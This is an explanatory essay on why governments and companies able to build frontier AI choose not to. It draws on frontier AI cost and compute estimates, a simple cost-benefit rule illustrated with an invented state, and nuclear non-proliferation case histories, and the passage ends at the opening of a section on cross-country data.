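# Why governments, companies and laboratories that could build frontier AI choose not to

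## What it means to decline a technology one could build

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which only a handful of companies build. In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the European Union's executive arm), told the European Parliament that Europe could draw great value from such systems without building them: "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology." A year earlier, according to Soares and Jahangir's *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means* (2026), the official line had been that European AI was "essential to Europe's future independence".

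The European Union and many other rich governments and companies do not build frontier AI. One possible explanation is limited supply. A supply-side control, such as an export ban, makes a technology harder or more expensive to obtain. A supply-side control on the chips, chip-making machines or data centres that frontier AI needs is a hardware barrier. A demand-side explanation concerns what an actor wants, however hard it is to get. Such explanations matter most for capable actors, meaning governments, companies or laboratories that could obtain the money, chips, energy and skilled people for a frontier system if they chose to. A capable actor shows restraint when it does not build, does not finish or does not release a technology within its reach.

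The best-known precedent is the atomic bomb. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that "no country has resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it was physically able to. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, quotes him in the magazine Asterisk as an example of the belief that only technical barriers matter. From the 1950s a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued the bomb, and North Korea and Pakistan later showed that even a country of modest means could get it. Only nine countries have it today, Robichaud argues, because the vast majority weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against it. He admits that this risks oversimplifying, and it does, because many states never came near having the means and so never faced the decision.

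### Five ways of holding back

An actor that could build a technology may never start a programme, which leaves almost no evidence for historians. Stopping partway leaves much more, because somebody had to cancel a budget and reassign the staff. An actor can also pay to use what someone else has built, which amounts to assured access if that right of use is dependable. A laboratory can build a model but keep it in-house, or choose staged release, which means publishing it in steps or to selected users first while risks are studied. An actor can also hedge by keeping the ability to build quickly and leaving it unused. Robichaud counts about two dozen countries that hold some nuclear capability in this way.

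These approaches overlap. A government can buy access and hedge at the same time, and Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, recommends roughly this for Europe. She told Soares and Jahangir that Europe needs "enough technical depth in models and hardware" to keep its advantages in applying AI, but need not win the race for scale.

Non-release is the form that outsiders most easily misread, because developers train many models that they never meant to publish. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists such models among the ordinary costs of research. If a laboratory trains fifty experimental models and publishes one, the forty-nine unpublished models are not in themselves evidence of restraint.

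### A test for a real refusal

An actor has declined a technology only if three conditions hold. It had the means to build the technology at the time, no outside power would have prevented the attempt, and it held back because of something other than lack of means, such as a better alternative, fear of the consequences, disbelief in the technology or a vote.

The words "at the time" matter because the cost of the most expensive training run has grown roughly tenfold since OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, according to a chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* based on a public database. A company that could have paid for a leading model in 2023 but chose not to may be unable to afford one now, so nobody can infer from its absence today whether it wants to build one.

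A government can decline a technology only if it is free to build it, as Cold War alliances show. The United States, in Robichaud's account, repeatedly promised to protect allies in Europe and Asia that went without nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its own alliance, the Warsaw Pact. Governments under American protection could weigh that protection against building a bomb and decide for themselves. Warsaw Pact governments had little such choice, so their lack of nuclear weapons is poor evidence of what they wanted.

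AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a collection of case studies, uses a stricter standard. It looks for actors that expected substantial value from a technology and gave it up because of harms that would not fall directly on them. A government that buys AI because buying is cheaper does not meet that standard, but it meets the wider test above if it could have built the AI itself. The stricter standard is better for studying conscience and public pressure, but the wider test is more useful for judging how much hardware barriers prevent, which depends on how many actors would abstain without any barrier, for whatever reason.

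Either standard is hard to apply, because outsiders see the outcome but seldom the motive, and "we chose not to" is more flattering than "we could not". Europe is an example. Von der Leyen's *State of the Union 2026 Address* credits the Union with a huge market, a rich pool of savings and one of the world's leading currencies. In the same passage she complains that Europe fragments its capital, and later that it needs a greater appetite for risk. Europe has the wealth, but it is unclear whether anyone could gather enough of it behind one project. Failing to organise a project lies somewhere between being unwilling and being unable, and the Commission's new position could be read either way.

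An actor that never wanted to build can also blame a shortage of chips. Some actors that appear to have declined a technology are pursuing it in secret. In the 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had a covert weapons programme. Its inspection system, which relied on each state's own declarations, had missed all three.

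The most useful evidence is how an actor behaves when its circumstances change. If its means grow, or a barrier falls, and it still does not build, lack of means was probably not the reason. Papers that officials wrote for each other before a decision also deserve more weight than speeches they gave after it.

### What a frontier system takes in late 2026

Whether an actor had the means to build a frontier system depends on how much computation that takes. Researchers usually measure the size of such a system by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the frontier at 10^26 operations. By mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI found that the largest runs had grown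 roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

A single frontier training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In a 2024 study of models such as GPT-4, Epoch AI attributed 47–67% of the development cost to hardware, 29–49% to research staff and only 2–6% to energy. But the final run, which produces the released model, is a small part of the total. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went on final runs. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the company did not release. For 2025, Epoch AI gave a projected research figure of about $9 billion. Quoting the price of the final run as the price of a frontier model therefore understates it by roughly a factor of ten.

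Current budgets are larger still. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2026 compute commitment at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include the cost of serving customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, and if Anthropic does the same, it now spends about $20 billion a year on making models.

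Customers pay much of the cost of frontier AI, which puts a newcomer at a disadvantage. Anthropic's share-sale filing shows that it took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter and still made an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, found $895.4 billion of compute commitments in the same filing, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also reported the return to a loss. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, writes that the company needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup such commitments. A government or company that starts today without a billion users would bear nearly the whole cost itself.

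Chips and power determine the physical scale of frontier AI development. Epoch AI estimated how many chips the five leading developers were using in December 2025, counting them in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia processor.

| Developer | Chips in use, H100 equivalents (median estimate) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
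| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's chips drew 1.9 gigawatts at that point, enough for about 1.5 million American homes, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years before. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies, so a developer doesn't need to own a data centre, but someone has to build it. Both companies have few staff for their size. Epoch AI puts yearly revenue per employee at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, more than at any other large technology company. So few people can account for a third of development costs only if each researcher is paid very highly, which is difficult for any government limited to civil-service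 pay.

All five developers in the table are American or belong to American companies. Chinese firms come next, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* counts six leading ones, whose combined AI revenue is about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their research compute spending when they sold shares. They spent $141 million and $216 million respectively over twelve months, each less than a twentieth of OpenAI's 2024 figure. Followers can spend less than leaders because they can learn which ideas are worth trying from published work, rumours and the leaders' own models. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to devote a larger share of their research compute to final runs. MiniMax fits, at 22.6% against OpenAI's 9.6%, but Z.ai, at 12.3%, does not clearly fit, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

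Companies that don't lead in AI can still stay close to those that do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* places Z.ai's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. The cost of staying that close is uncertain, because Z.ai has disclosed its spending only through 2025 and may have spent far more on GLM-5.3. It is surely much lower than the cost of leading, and it is falling. More actors could therefore afford to follow than to lead, so anyone who claims that a company or state "could have built frontier AI" needs to specify whether they mean leading or following.

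Belfield expected rising costs to put frontier training runs out of reach of almost every company and all academic groups and start-ups, leaving governments five to ten firms to watch. He also noted that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods under international export guidelines has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. That concentration makes hardware barriers attractive to governments. But Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest belongs to many holders, few of whom could assemble a frontier-sized share alone, though some chips do belong to people who don't train frontier models with them. Some holders may earn more by renting out their chips. SpaceX, itself a developer, now rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and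 Google.

### A rule for sorting the explanations

A simple rule keeps the explanations apart. Let O be the value to an actor of owning the technology, A the value of its best alternative after paying for it, P the penalties it would suffer for building, and C the cost of building. Then

v = O − A − P, and the actor builds if v is greater than C.

Hardware barriers raise C, as export controls on nuclear equipment did for the bomb. Assured access raises A, because a state that can rely on someone else's model loses less by having none of its own. A security guarantee raises A for nuclear weapons in the same way. Sanctions raise P, and so do norms, the shared expectations about what a respectable actor does or refuses to do. P also includes an actor's own conscience, as a penalty it imposes on itself. Doubt about whether the technology will work, or be worth much, lowers O. Domestic politics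 decides whose estimates of O, A and P count, since a defence ministry and a finance ministry in the same government may estimate them very differently.

An actor is capable if it could raise the cost, C. If it could not, v has no influence on the outcome, and not building is not a refusal. The formula also covers release. A laboratory with a finished model has already spent most of C, and its decision depends on what publishing would earn, what keeping the model in-house is worth, and what harm or blame publishing would bring.

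Anyone can fit the rule to any outcome afterwards by choosing suitable values, so it explains nothing until somebody measures one of its terms independently or observes that term changing. It also treats a government as a single calculating decision-maker. It is still useful because anyone applying it has to state a claim such as "the export ban worked" in a form that evidence could contradict.

### An invented case

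Norland is an invented middle power, a state with considerable resources that is neither the United States nor China. All figures are in billions of dollars over five years. A one-gigawatt data centre costs 38 to build and 4.5 to run. Researchers, data and everything else cost 17.5, so the total cost, C, is 60. Norland values a frontier system of its own at 150. Buying access from a foreign company is worth 100 after fees, and building would annoy its allies at a cost of 5. The gain from building instead of buying, before subtracting C, is therefore v = 150 − 100 − 5 = 45. Norland does not build, because v is less than C.

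| What changes | O | A | P | v | C | Norland builds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | 100 | 5 | 45 | 60 | No |
| Export ban on chips | 150 | 100 | 5 | 45 | 90 | No |
| Foreign supplier becomes unreliable | 150 | 70 | 5 | 75 | 60 | Yes |
| Unreliable supplier and export ban | 150 | 70 | 5 | 75 | 90 | No |
| Unreliable supplier and threat of sanctions | 150 | 70 | 25 | 55 | 60 | No |
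| Unreliable supplier, AI a fifth less useful | 120 | 56 | 5 | 59 | 60 | No |
| Defence ministry decides | 190 | 100 | 5 | 85 | 60 | Yes |

Five of the seven rows have the same "No" in the last column, and an observer who sees only that column can't tell them apart. When the supplier is reliable, the export ban raises the cost by half but doesn't change the decision, because Norland was not going to build anyway. The government that imposed the ban could still easily take the credit. When the supplier becomes unreliable, Norland would build without the ban but not with it. In general, a barrier changes the decision only when v lies between the cost without it and the cost with it, here between 60 and 90.

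Doubt about AI has a weaker effect than one might expect because it lowers the value of both Norland's own system and the access it would otherwise buy. If the technology turns out a fifth less useful, O falls by 30 and A by 14, so v drops by only 16, from 75 to 59, which is just enough here. A state that doubts AI altogether will neither build nor buy, while one that doubts only its own engineers will keep buying access.

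Norland could also hedge by funding a national research team and a modest computing centre. Suppose these cost 3, and that without them Norland could not start building in time if its supplier became unreliable. If the supplier did become unreliable, building would bring a surplus of 75 − 60 = 15. The hedge therefore pays for itself if the chance of losing reliable access is greater than 3 in 15, or one in five. If the chance is lower, a government that thinks only about money would save the 3 and rely on its supplier.

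## Case histories: why states gave up or never sought nuclear weapons

Scholars have long used budgets, memoirs and cabinet papers to argue about why so few states have nuclear weapons. Until the mid-1990s most American officials and academics thought it obvious that a state wanted the bomb if, and only if, it faced a serious military threat that it could not meet in any other way. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan (1996) argued that this view was dangerously incomplete. He used an estimate that about thirty countries already had the industry and the scientists to build a bomb in a crash programme, so in the long run the spread of nuclear weapons would depend mainly on what those countries wanted.

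### Sagan's three models

Sagan sorted the explanations into three models. The security model draws on neorealism, which holds that states must protect themselves because no world government will. A strong state that faces a nuclear rival builds its own bomb. A weak one seeks a nuclear-armed ally that will promise to retaliate on its behalf, though it can't be sure the ally would put its own cities at risk. Each new arsenal threatens another state, so the weapons spread in a chain, from the United States to the Soviet Union, China, India and Pakistan. In this model, a government does without the bomb because nobody threatens it, because an old threat has gone, or because it has enough confidence in an ally's promise.

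A state may also hold back because its neighbours do. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Each state would most like to be the only nuclear power in its region, but it will accept a region with none if inspections give it enough warning of cheating. If the security model is right, the nuclear powers' promise hardly matters, because keeping it would not make a non-nuclear state any safer from its neighbours.

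Sagan thought the evidence for this model was weaker than it looked. Much of it comes from leaders' own explanations, and leaders prefer to say they acted for the nation's safety. Most of the rest comes from timing. Historians who know that a government built a bomb or gave up its program look back for a new or fading threat to explain the decision, and most countries' histories contain enough of both for them to find one.

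The domestic politics model focuses on the people inside a state who would gain from a weapons programme, namely nuclear energy officials, parts of the armed forces, and politicians seeking votes. Scientists, attracted by the work and the money, win support from officers, and together they persuade ministers that a foreign danger requires their project. India is the main example. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after fighting a war with India, but India did not explode a device of its own until 1974. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed an arsenal, partly because of its estimated cost of $42–84 million. Homi Bhabha, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, said fifty bombs would cost less than $21 million, but his figure left out the reactors. Shastri compromised by approving preparatory research, which Bhabha's successor halted. After the successor died in 1971, the pro-bomb scientists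 turned to Indira Gandhi.

When India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, its defence minister had known about the test for ten days and its foreign minister for two. Nobody had asked the armed forces how they would use such a weapon. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's popularity, which had been at an all-time low, rose by a third within a month. Sagan admitted that there is no firm evidence of her motive, but a government responding to a military threat would normally have consulted its military.

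One explanation for nuclear restraint is a change in who holds power at home. A new government can end the weapons programme and blame the old one for it, or the bomb's supporters can lose influence to people with other interests. An outgoing government may also give up the weapons because it doesn't trust its successors with them.

The norms model concerns what weapons symbolise. Some poor countries keep a loss-making national airline because a modern state is supposed to have one, and a bomb can serve the same purpose. Sagan concluded that French leaders, above all Charles de Gaulle, wanted the bomb as proof that France was still a great power. Prime Minister Pierre Mendès-France started secret weapons research in December 1954, and the defence ministry released money for a prototype in May 1955. Both decisions came before the Suez crisis of 1956, which is usually credited with teaching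 France not to rely on the United States, after American and Soviet pressure forced French and British troops out of Egypt. Britain already had the bomb by then and still had to withdraw. West Germany, Italy, Sweden, Switzerland, Belgium, Norway and the Netherlands faced a similar Soviet threat to France's and did not build nuclear weapons.

The NPT changed what nuclear weapons symbolized. In the 1960s a nuclear test brought a country prestige, but by the 1990s it associated the country with Iraq and North Korea. A government that cared about its standing therefore had reason to give the weapons up.

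### South Africa and Ukraine under each model

South Africa is the only state that has built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them. It made six between 1980 and 1989, dismantled them by 1991 and revealed them in 1993. President F. W. de Klerk explained this to parliament purely in terms of security. The government had feared Soviet expansion in southern Africa, especially after Cuban troops began arriving in Angola in 1975, and could not count on outside help. By the end of the 1980s, Angola had a ceasefire, a settlement had provided for Namibia's independence, and the Cold War was over.

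The dates at the start and end of the programme do not fit his account well. South Africa's Atomic Energy Board began preliminary research in 1971, with the approval of the minister of mines. It tested a scale model in May 1974, and the prime minister approved a small number of explosive devices later that year, before Cuban troops arrived in Angola. Scientists from the programme said that the nuclear and mining industries had wanted explosives for civil engineering. The first device was too big for an aircraft to carry, which is odd if it was meant as a deterrent. De Klerk asked for a report on dismantling the weapons as soon as he became president in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell. His government dismantled the bombs before international inspectors could watch and burned the plans and the records of its decisions. Sagan inferred that it feared leaving the weapons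 to the African National Congress, the liberation movement that was likely to govern next.

Sagan did not apply the norms model to South Africa. Under that model, an outcast government gave up the bomb and joined the NPT when it wanted to regain international respectability. The secrecy counts against this reading, since a government that wanted credit for its renunciation would be unlikely to hide it for two years. The head of the Atomic Energy Corporation later said that ministers had considered an immediate announcement but judged the country's political transition too delicate, which again suggests an explanation based on domestic politics.

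Ukraine inherited more than 4,000 nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Moscow kept the launch codes, so Ukraine would have had to work to make the arsenal usable, though it had a missile industry and the engineers to try. Its parliament voted in November 1994 to join the NPT as a non-nuclear state, and the last warheads left by June 1996.

The security explanation for Ukraine's nuclear disarmament is that many Ukrainians could not imagine Russia as an enemy, and that assurances from the United States and other powers covered the remaining risk. Some prominent neorealists thought at the time that Russia was a serious danger and that only nuclear weapons would deter it. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and its full invasion in 2022 proved them right about the danger, but the explanation depends on what officials in Kyiv believed in 1994.

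The domestic model does not explain well why Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons. Support for keeping an arsenal rose from 18% in May 1992 to as much as 45% in the summer of 1993, retired generals lobbied for it, and President Leonid Kuchma came from the missile industry. If the model were right, these conditions would have led Ukraine to keep its weapons.

Sagan preferred the norms model for Ukraine. In July 1990, while still a Soviet republic, Ukraine declared by 355 votes to 4 that it would have no nuclear weapons, mainly to strengthen its claim to independence. Anyone who later wanted to keep the arsenal therefore had to argue for breaking a public promise. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also made it easier for Western governments to threaten economic penalties together. Because of the treaty, American money for removing the warheads looked like help in keeping a commitment rather than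 one country buying another's weapons. The money fits the other models too, because a government short of cash may simply have taken the best offer. Sagan conceded that nobody can know whether Ukraine would have disarmed without the treaty.

### Exporters, nationalists and protected allies

Later scholars tried to specify which governments hold back. In *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, the political scientist Etel Solingen (1994) pointed out that several countries changed their nuclear policies over thirty years while their enemies stayed much the same, which the security model has trouble explaining. Protection by an ally did not explain the changes either. Egypt, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa turned away from the bomb without such a guarantee, while North Korea, Iraq, Pakistan and Israel were not persuaded to do so by their ties to a superpower.

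Etel Solingen argued that a state's nuclear choices depend on the coalition in power. Banks, exporters and finance ministries depend on foreign markets, loans and investors. A bomb programme uses up public money, alarms the neighbours and invites sanctions, so a government that relies on these groups has good reason to avoid one. A government that relies on protected industries, the armed forces and nationalist or radical religious movements has less to lose abroad and more to gain at home. According to the Wilson Center's summary of her later work, such governments tend to have nationalist myths and spending that escapes budgetary oversight. Argentina and Brazil, which had not fought each other since 1828, kept their nuclear options open for two decades and gave them up after liberalising civilian governments took over. Argentina did so even though it had lost a war to nuclear-armed Britain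 in 1982.

In *Nuclear Logics*, Solingen extended the argument to nine cases in two regions. East Asian governments, which grew rich on trade, have mostly renounced nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, with North Korea as the exception. Several Middle Eastern governments have sought them, with Egypt as the exception.

The theory implies that restraint built on trade should weaken when trade does. Solingen (2017), in *What explains nuclear choices in East Asia*, asked whether the region's restraint could last after President Trump turned away from the open economy that the United States had led. A weakness of the theory is that Solingen allowed that a trading state might still seek the bomb if an inward-looking neighbour was doing so, and the security model would also explain that choice by the neighbour's actions.

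In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jacques Hymans studied individual leaders in France, Australia, Argentina and India. The few who definitely wanted the bomb were what he calls oppositional nationalists, who saw their nation as locked in conflict with an enemy and as that enemy's equal or better. Fear made the threat seem greater and more urgent to them, and pride made building their own bomb attractive in itself. Nobody can predict the consequences of going nuclear with much confidence, so leaders rely on their prior beliefs.

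Hymans (2009), in *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, argued that instead of asking why there are so few nuclear states, scholars should ask "Why are there any at all?" If he is right, most restraint needs no special explanation because most leaders never want the bomb, and treaties and export controls deserve little credit for it. The theory is hard to test because researchers must identify "oppositional nationalist" leaders from evidence that predates their nuclear decisions. Otherwise the term would simply mean a leader who wanted the bomb.

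Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's *Nuclear Politics* (2016) returns to security as the explanation, but considers the state's adversaries and allies as well as the state itself. In their theory, a state needs both willingness and opportunity to build a bomb. It is willing when a bomb would improve its security by more than the programme costs, and it has the opportunity when no adversary can credibly threaten to attack the programme before it succeeds. Both depend on how serious the threat is, how strong the state is against its adversaries without nuclear weapons, and whether an ally protects it. The book applies this theory to sixteen countries, some of which appear below.

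| Threat | Strength against adversaries | Allied protection | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | Any | Does not want the bomb enough | Brazil |
| High | Strong | None | Builds | Soviet Union |
| High | Weak | None | Wants it but cannot get it | Iraq |
| High | Any | Reliable | Does not want the bomb enough | Japan |
| High | Weak | Doubtful | Builds behind the ally's shield | Pakistan |
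| High | Weak | Doubtful, and the ally threatens to leave | Gives up | Taiwan |

Brazil had uranium, industry and a wish for prestige, and by the 1980s it could make weapons-grade material, but it had no enemy to use a bomb against. "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats," said its navy minister, Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca. Iraq, by contrast, was bombed, sanctioned and finally invaded by its adversaries, so its lack of a bomb does not count as a refusal in the sense set out earlier.

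Pakistan and Taiwan look alike until the last step, when the United States threatened Taiwan but in effect let Pakistan go ahead, because in the 1980s it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. The theory can be used to predict when a threat from an ally will work, but whether the ally will make the threat depends on what else the ally wants.

Debs and Monteiro are sceptical of supply-side controls used alone. A few nuclear weapons do so much for a state's survival that its demand for them barely responds to price, so restricting materials may only make the bomb more expensive. Several states acquired nuclear weapons despite such restrictions. Suppliers also try hardest to block the states that most want the bomb, so one cannot judge how well the controls work by simply counting successes and failures.

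### When an ally protects, and when it threatens

A security guarantee reduces a state's willingness to build nuclear weapons, as Sweden and Japan show. Sweden was officially neutral and among the leaders in nuclear technology in the 1950s. Debs and Monteiro argue that it dropped the idea of a bomb when tension in Europe eased and it realised that the United States would help against a Soviet attack. Japan never had much reason to doubt American protection.

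But the same guarantee can also help a state build nuclear weapons, because an adversary will hesitate to bomb the nuclear sites of a country with a powerful ally. If the protection is strong enough to deter that strike but doesn't cover everything the protected state cares about, the state still has a reason to build weapons and is safer while it does so. A partial guarantee can therefore be worse than none for a patron that wants to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

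Patrons therefore use threats as well. Debs and Monteiro argue that threats work only on allies too weak to manage alone. A strong ally could leave the alliance and build anyway, so its patron has to win it over with troops, treaties and weapons. Taiwan was a weak ally. After Washington's rapprochement with China in the 1970s, it had strong reason to want a bomb, but it depended completely on the remaining American support, so the United States could force it to end its weapons program.

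West Germany had the industry to build nuclear weapons and stood on the front line of the Cold War. Gerzhoy (2015) concludes in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that its history between 1954 and 1969 suggests a promise of protection may not be enough to restrain an ally unless the patron also threatens to withdraw it. Debs and Monteiro add a reason for Washington's firmness. The prospect of a West German bomb frightened Moscow so much that the United States feared being dragged into a war over it. France alarmed the Soviet Union far less, and both superpowers tolerated its bomb in 1960.

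Scholars disagree about why South Korea retreated from its nuclear weapons programme. In the early 1970s the Nixon administration withdrew an army division from the country and improved relations with China. President Park Chung-hee saw Taiwan losing its place in American plans, feared that South Korea would be next, and started a secret weapons programme. Niv Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, attributes Park's retreat in the mid-1970s to American threats of abandonment. Debs and Monteiro credit renewed American guarantees. Both may be right, because a threat to leave works best on a government that has just had reason to believe the ally might stay. On either account, threatening to withdraw American protection was risky, because doubt about that protection had started the programme.

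Many South Koreans again doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them. In a November 2022 survey, 53% thought it would do so in response to a North Korean nuclear attack if its own territory was safe, but 54% thought fear of retaliation would stop it if North Korea could hit American territory. In April 2023, 56% of South Koreans polled favoured a national nuclear deterrent.

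A threat to end an alliance penalizes building the bomb but leaves the government to choose, whereas a threat to bomb a reactor takes the decision away. The alliance threat therefore adds to P in the earlier rule. West Germany and South Korea pass the test for a real refusal, though I would say narrowly. Taiwan is a doubtful case, because a state that could not survive the penalty had little left to decide.

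### The reply from security

Sagan argued that the security model does not explain every nuclear decision, and he found the most exceptions in cases of restraint, though he did not deny that it explains most decisions to build. Farago reviews the same cases and finds security concerns behind each one. South Africa's programme may have begun with miners and scientists, but the military took it over and redesigned the bomb once the Soviet threat appeared. De Klerk hurried to destroy the weapons as a security measure, to keep them from people he did not trust. In India, Shastri asked the superpowers for protection after the Chinese test and told Bhabha to shorten the time needed to build an explosive. Ukraine insisted on written assurances in an international document before it disarmed. Even Argentina's turn to democracy followed from its defeat by Britain, which helped bring down the military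 government.

Farago adds two cases in which a government acted against what politics or norms favoured. In Iran, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the country after the 1979 revolution, thought nuclear weapons contrary to Islamic ideas of just war. He froze the reactor contracts the Shah had signed and cut the atomic agency's staff. Then Iraq invaded, used chemical weapons, and went on receiving help from both superpowers. In 1984 Iran asked a German company to finish its reactors. Over the next three years it called its scientists home and bought centrifuge designs and 400 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, the speaker of parliament, said in 1988 that moral teachings were "not very effective when war reaches a serious position".

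North Korea's official ideology, Juche, demands self-reliance, and its generals opposed giving up the nuclear programme. Kim Jong-il nevertheless agreed in 1994 to freeze and eventually dismantle it in return for two power reactors, relief from sanctions and normal relations with the United States. The Soviet Union had collapsed, North Korea's economy was failing, and the regime's survival depended on outside help.

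Iran supports Farago's argument better than North Korea does, because the norm came from the country's supreme leader and the war still weakened it. But three months after the revolution, well before the war, another senior cleric, Mohammad Beheshti, told aides that Iran needed nuclear weapons, so the war may have settled an existing argument. In North Korea, the evidence for the generals' opposition comes partly from the country's own negotiator, who used it to bargain for better terms. The government was also secretly pursuing enrichment by the late 1990s, and it tested six weapons between 2006 and 2017.

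The larger problem is that "security" in Farago's comparison covers an invasion, an economic collapse and the risk that a successor government inherits a bomb, a meaning so wide that no case could count against the security model. Solingen had already objected that the theory offers no way to specify in advance what counts as a threat or how large a change in the balance of power should alter nuclear policy. She also doubted that Iraq's later leaders saw Iran as Saddam Hussein had. Argentina's case also fits the domestic politics model, in which policy changes when the people governing change, although there a lost war caused the change of government.

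This objection does not refute Farago's narrower claim that when a government faces a severe and obvious military danger, domestic opponents of the bomb tend to lose the argument, despite the treaty norm. Pakistan, Israel and India all fit this pattern. The claim explains much less about governments in moderate danger, a group that includes most of the states that could have built a bomb and did not.

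### Policies that undo each other

If restraint has several causes, an outside power would want to act on all of them, and many of the measures Sagan derived from his models can be combined. Lenders can deduct the cost of a suspected weapons programme from a country's loans, which gives its finance ministry a reason to object. Foreign laboratories can offer weapons scientists other work. Permanent seats on the UN Security Council for Japan, Germany and India, provided they stay non-nuclear, would offer prestige without a bomb.

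Security guarantees conflict seriously with norms against nuclear weapons. To reassure an ally that faces a large conventional army, the United States has kept open the option of using nuclear weapons first. This reassures the ally that it needs no bomb of its own, but it also suggests to every other government that great powers make nuclear threats and that even the strongest conventional military in the world cannot do without them. A state that worries about a neighbour's chemical weapons can reasonably ask why it should manage with weaker deterrents.

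Withdrawing the guarantee to strengthen the norm could lead allies to seek their own nuclear weapons, as Park's South Korea shows. Sagan thought that Washington would eventually have to choose between gradually ending its allies' reliance on nuclear protection, while trying not to create new nuclear states, and continuing to ask others to renounce nuclear weapons while avoiding the conclusion that it should give up its own.

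He gave one example of the norm outweighing a security argument. In January 1995 the Clinton administration dropped its demand for a clause that would let states leave a planned ban on nuclear tests after ten years. Pentagon officials had argued that American security required it. The administration sided with other officials, who feared that non-nuclear states would see the clause as a breach of the promise to disarm and would refuse to make the NPT permanent.

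In 2023 the United States set up a joint group with South Korea to discuss nuclear planning and sent a nuclear-armed submarine to Busan, the first such visit in more than forty years. Farago thinks this is the right kind of response, and he warns against relying too heavily on norms elsewhere. Washington has pressed Saudi Arabia to promise not to enrich uranium, although the NPT permits it. Farago thinks continued pressure could push the Saudis toward Chinese and Russian reactor builders and leave the United States with less influence.

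### What a case history can settle

Case histories are most useful for establishing the order of events. The French decisions came before Suez, so the crisis cannot be the origin of the French bomb. Pretoria's 1974 approval came before the Cuban troops, so they cannot be the origin of South Africa's. The order of events gives weaker support to the domestic explanation for de Klerk's decision to disarm, because Soviet power was already receding when he took office and he could have seen it.

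Case histories can also show motive, when the records survive and the people in them had no reason to pretend. Often one of these conditions is missing. South Africa burned the files on its weapons programme, and Indira Gandhi never explained why she approved India's 1974 nuclear test. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's prime minister, said in 1974 that his country would not risk its economic future on a nuclear programme if it had enough conventional arms. He had a reason to say this, because he wanted those arms, and he had ordered work on a bomb two years earlier.

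A single well-documented case can refute a claim that something always happens. Argentina shows that a state can give up its nuclear ambitions without an ally's guarantee, and Pakistan shows that a state can build nuclear weapons with an American ally. But such cases can't show how often guarantees work, however many there are, because scholars choose countries that came close to the bomb or have good archives, and tend to leave out governments that never started. Debs and Monteiro tried to correct for this with short accounts of Greece, Saudi Arabia, Spain and Turkey, which did not start programmes although other theories predict that they would have. To learn how much each cause matters across all the states that could have built nuclear weapons, researchers also have to count the states that never tried.

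## Data across countries: statistics, forecasts and the centrifuge record

American officials counted potential nuclear states long before scholars did, because they wanted to know how many nuclear powers they would soon face. On 21 March 1963, President John F. Kennedy told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Later in the news conference, he said he could imagine as many as 25 in the 1970s (Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*).

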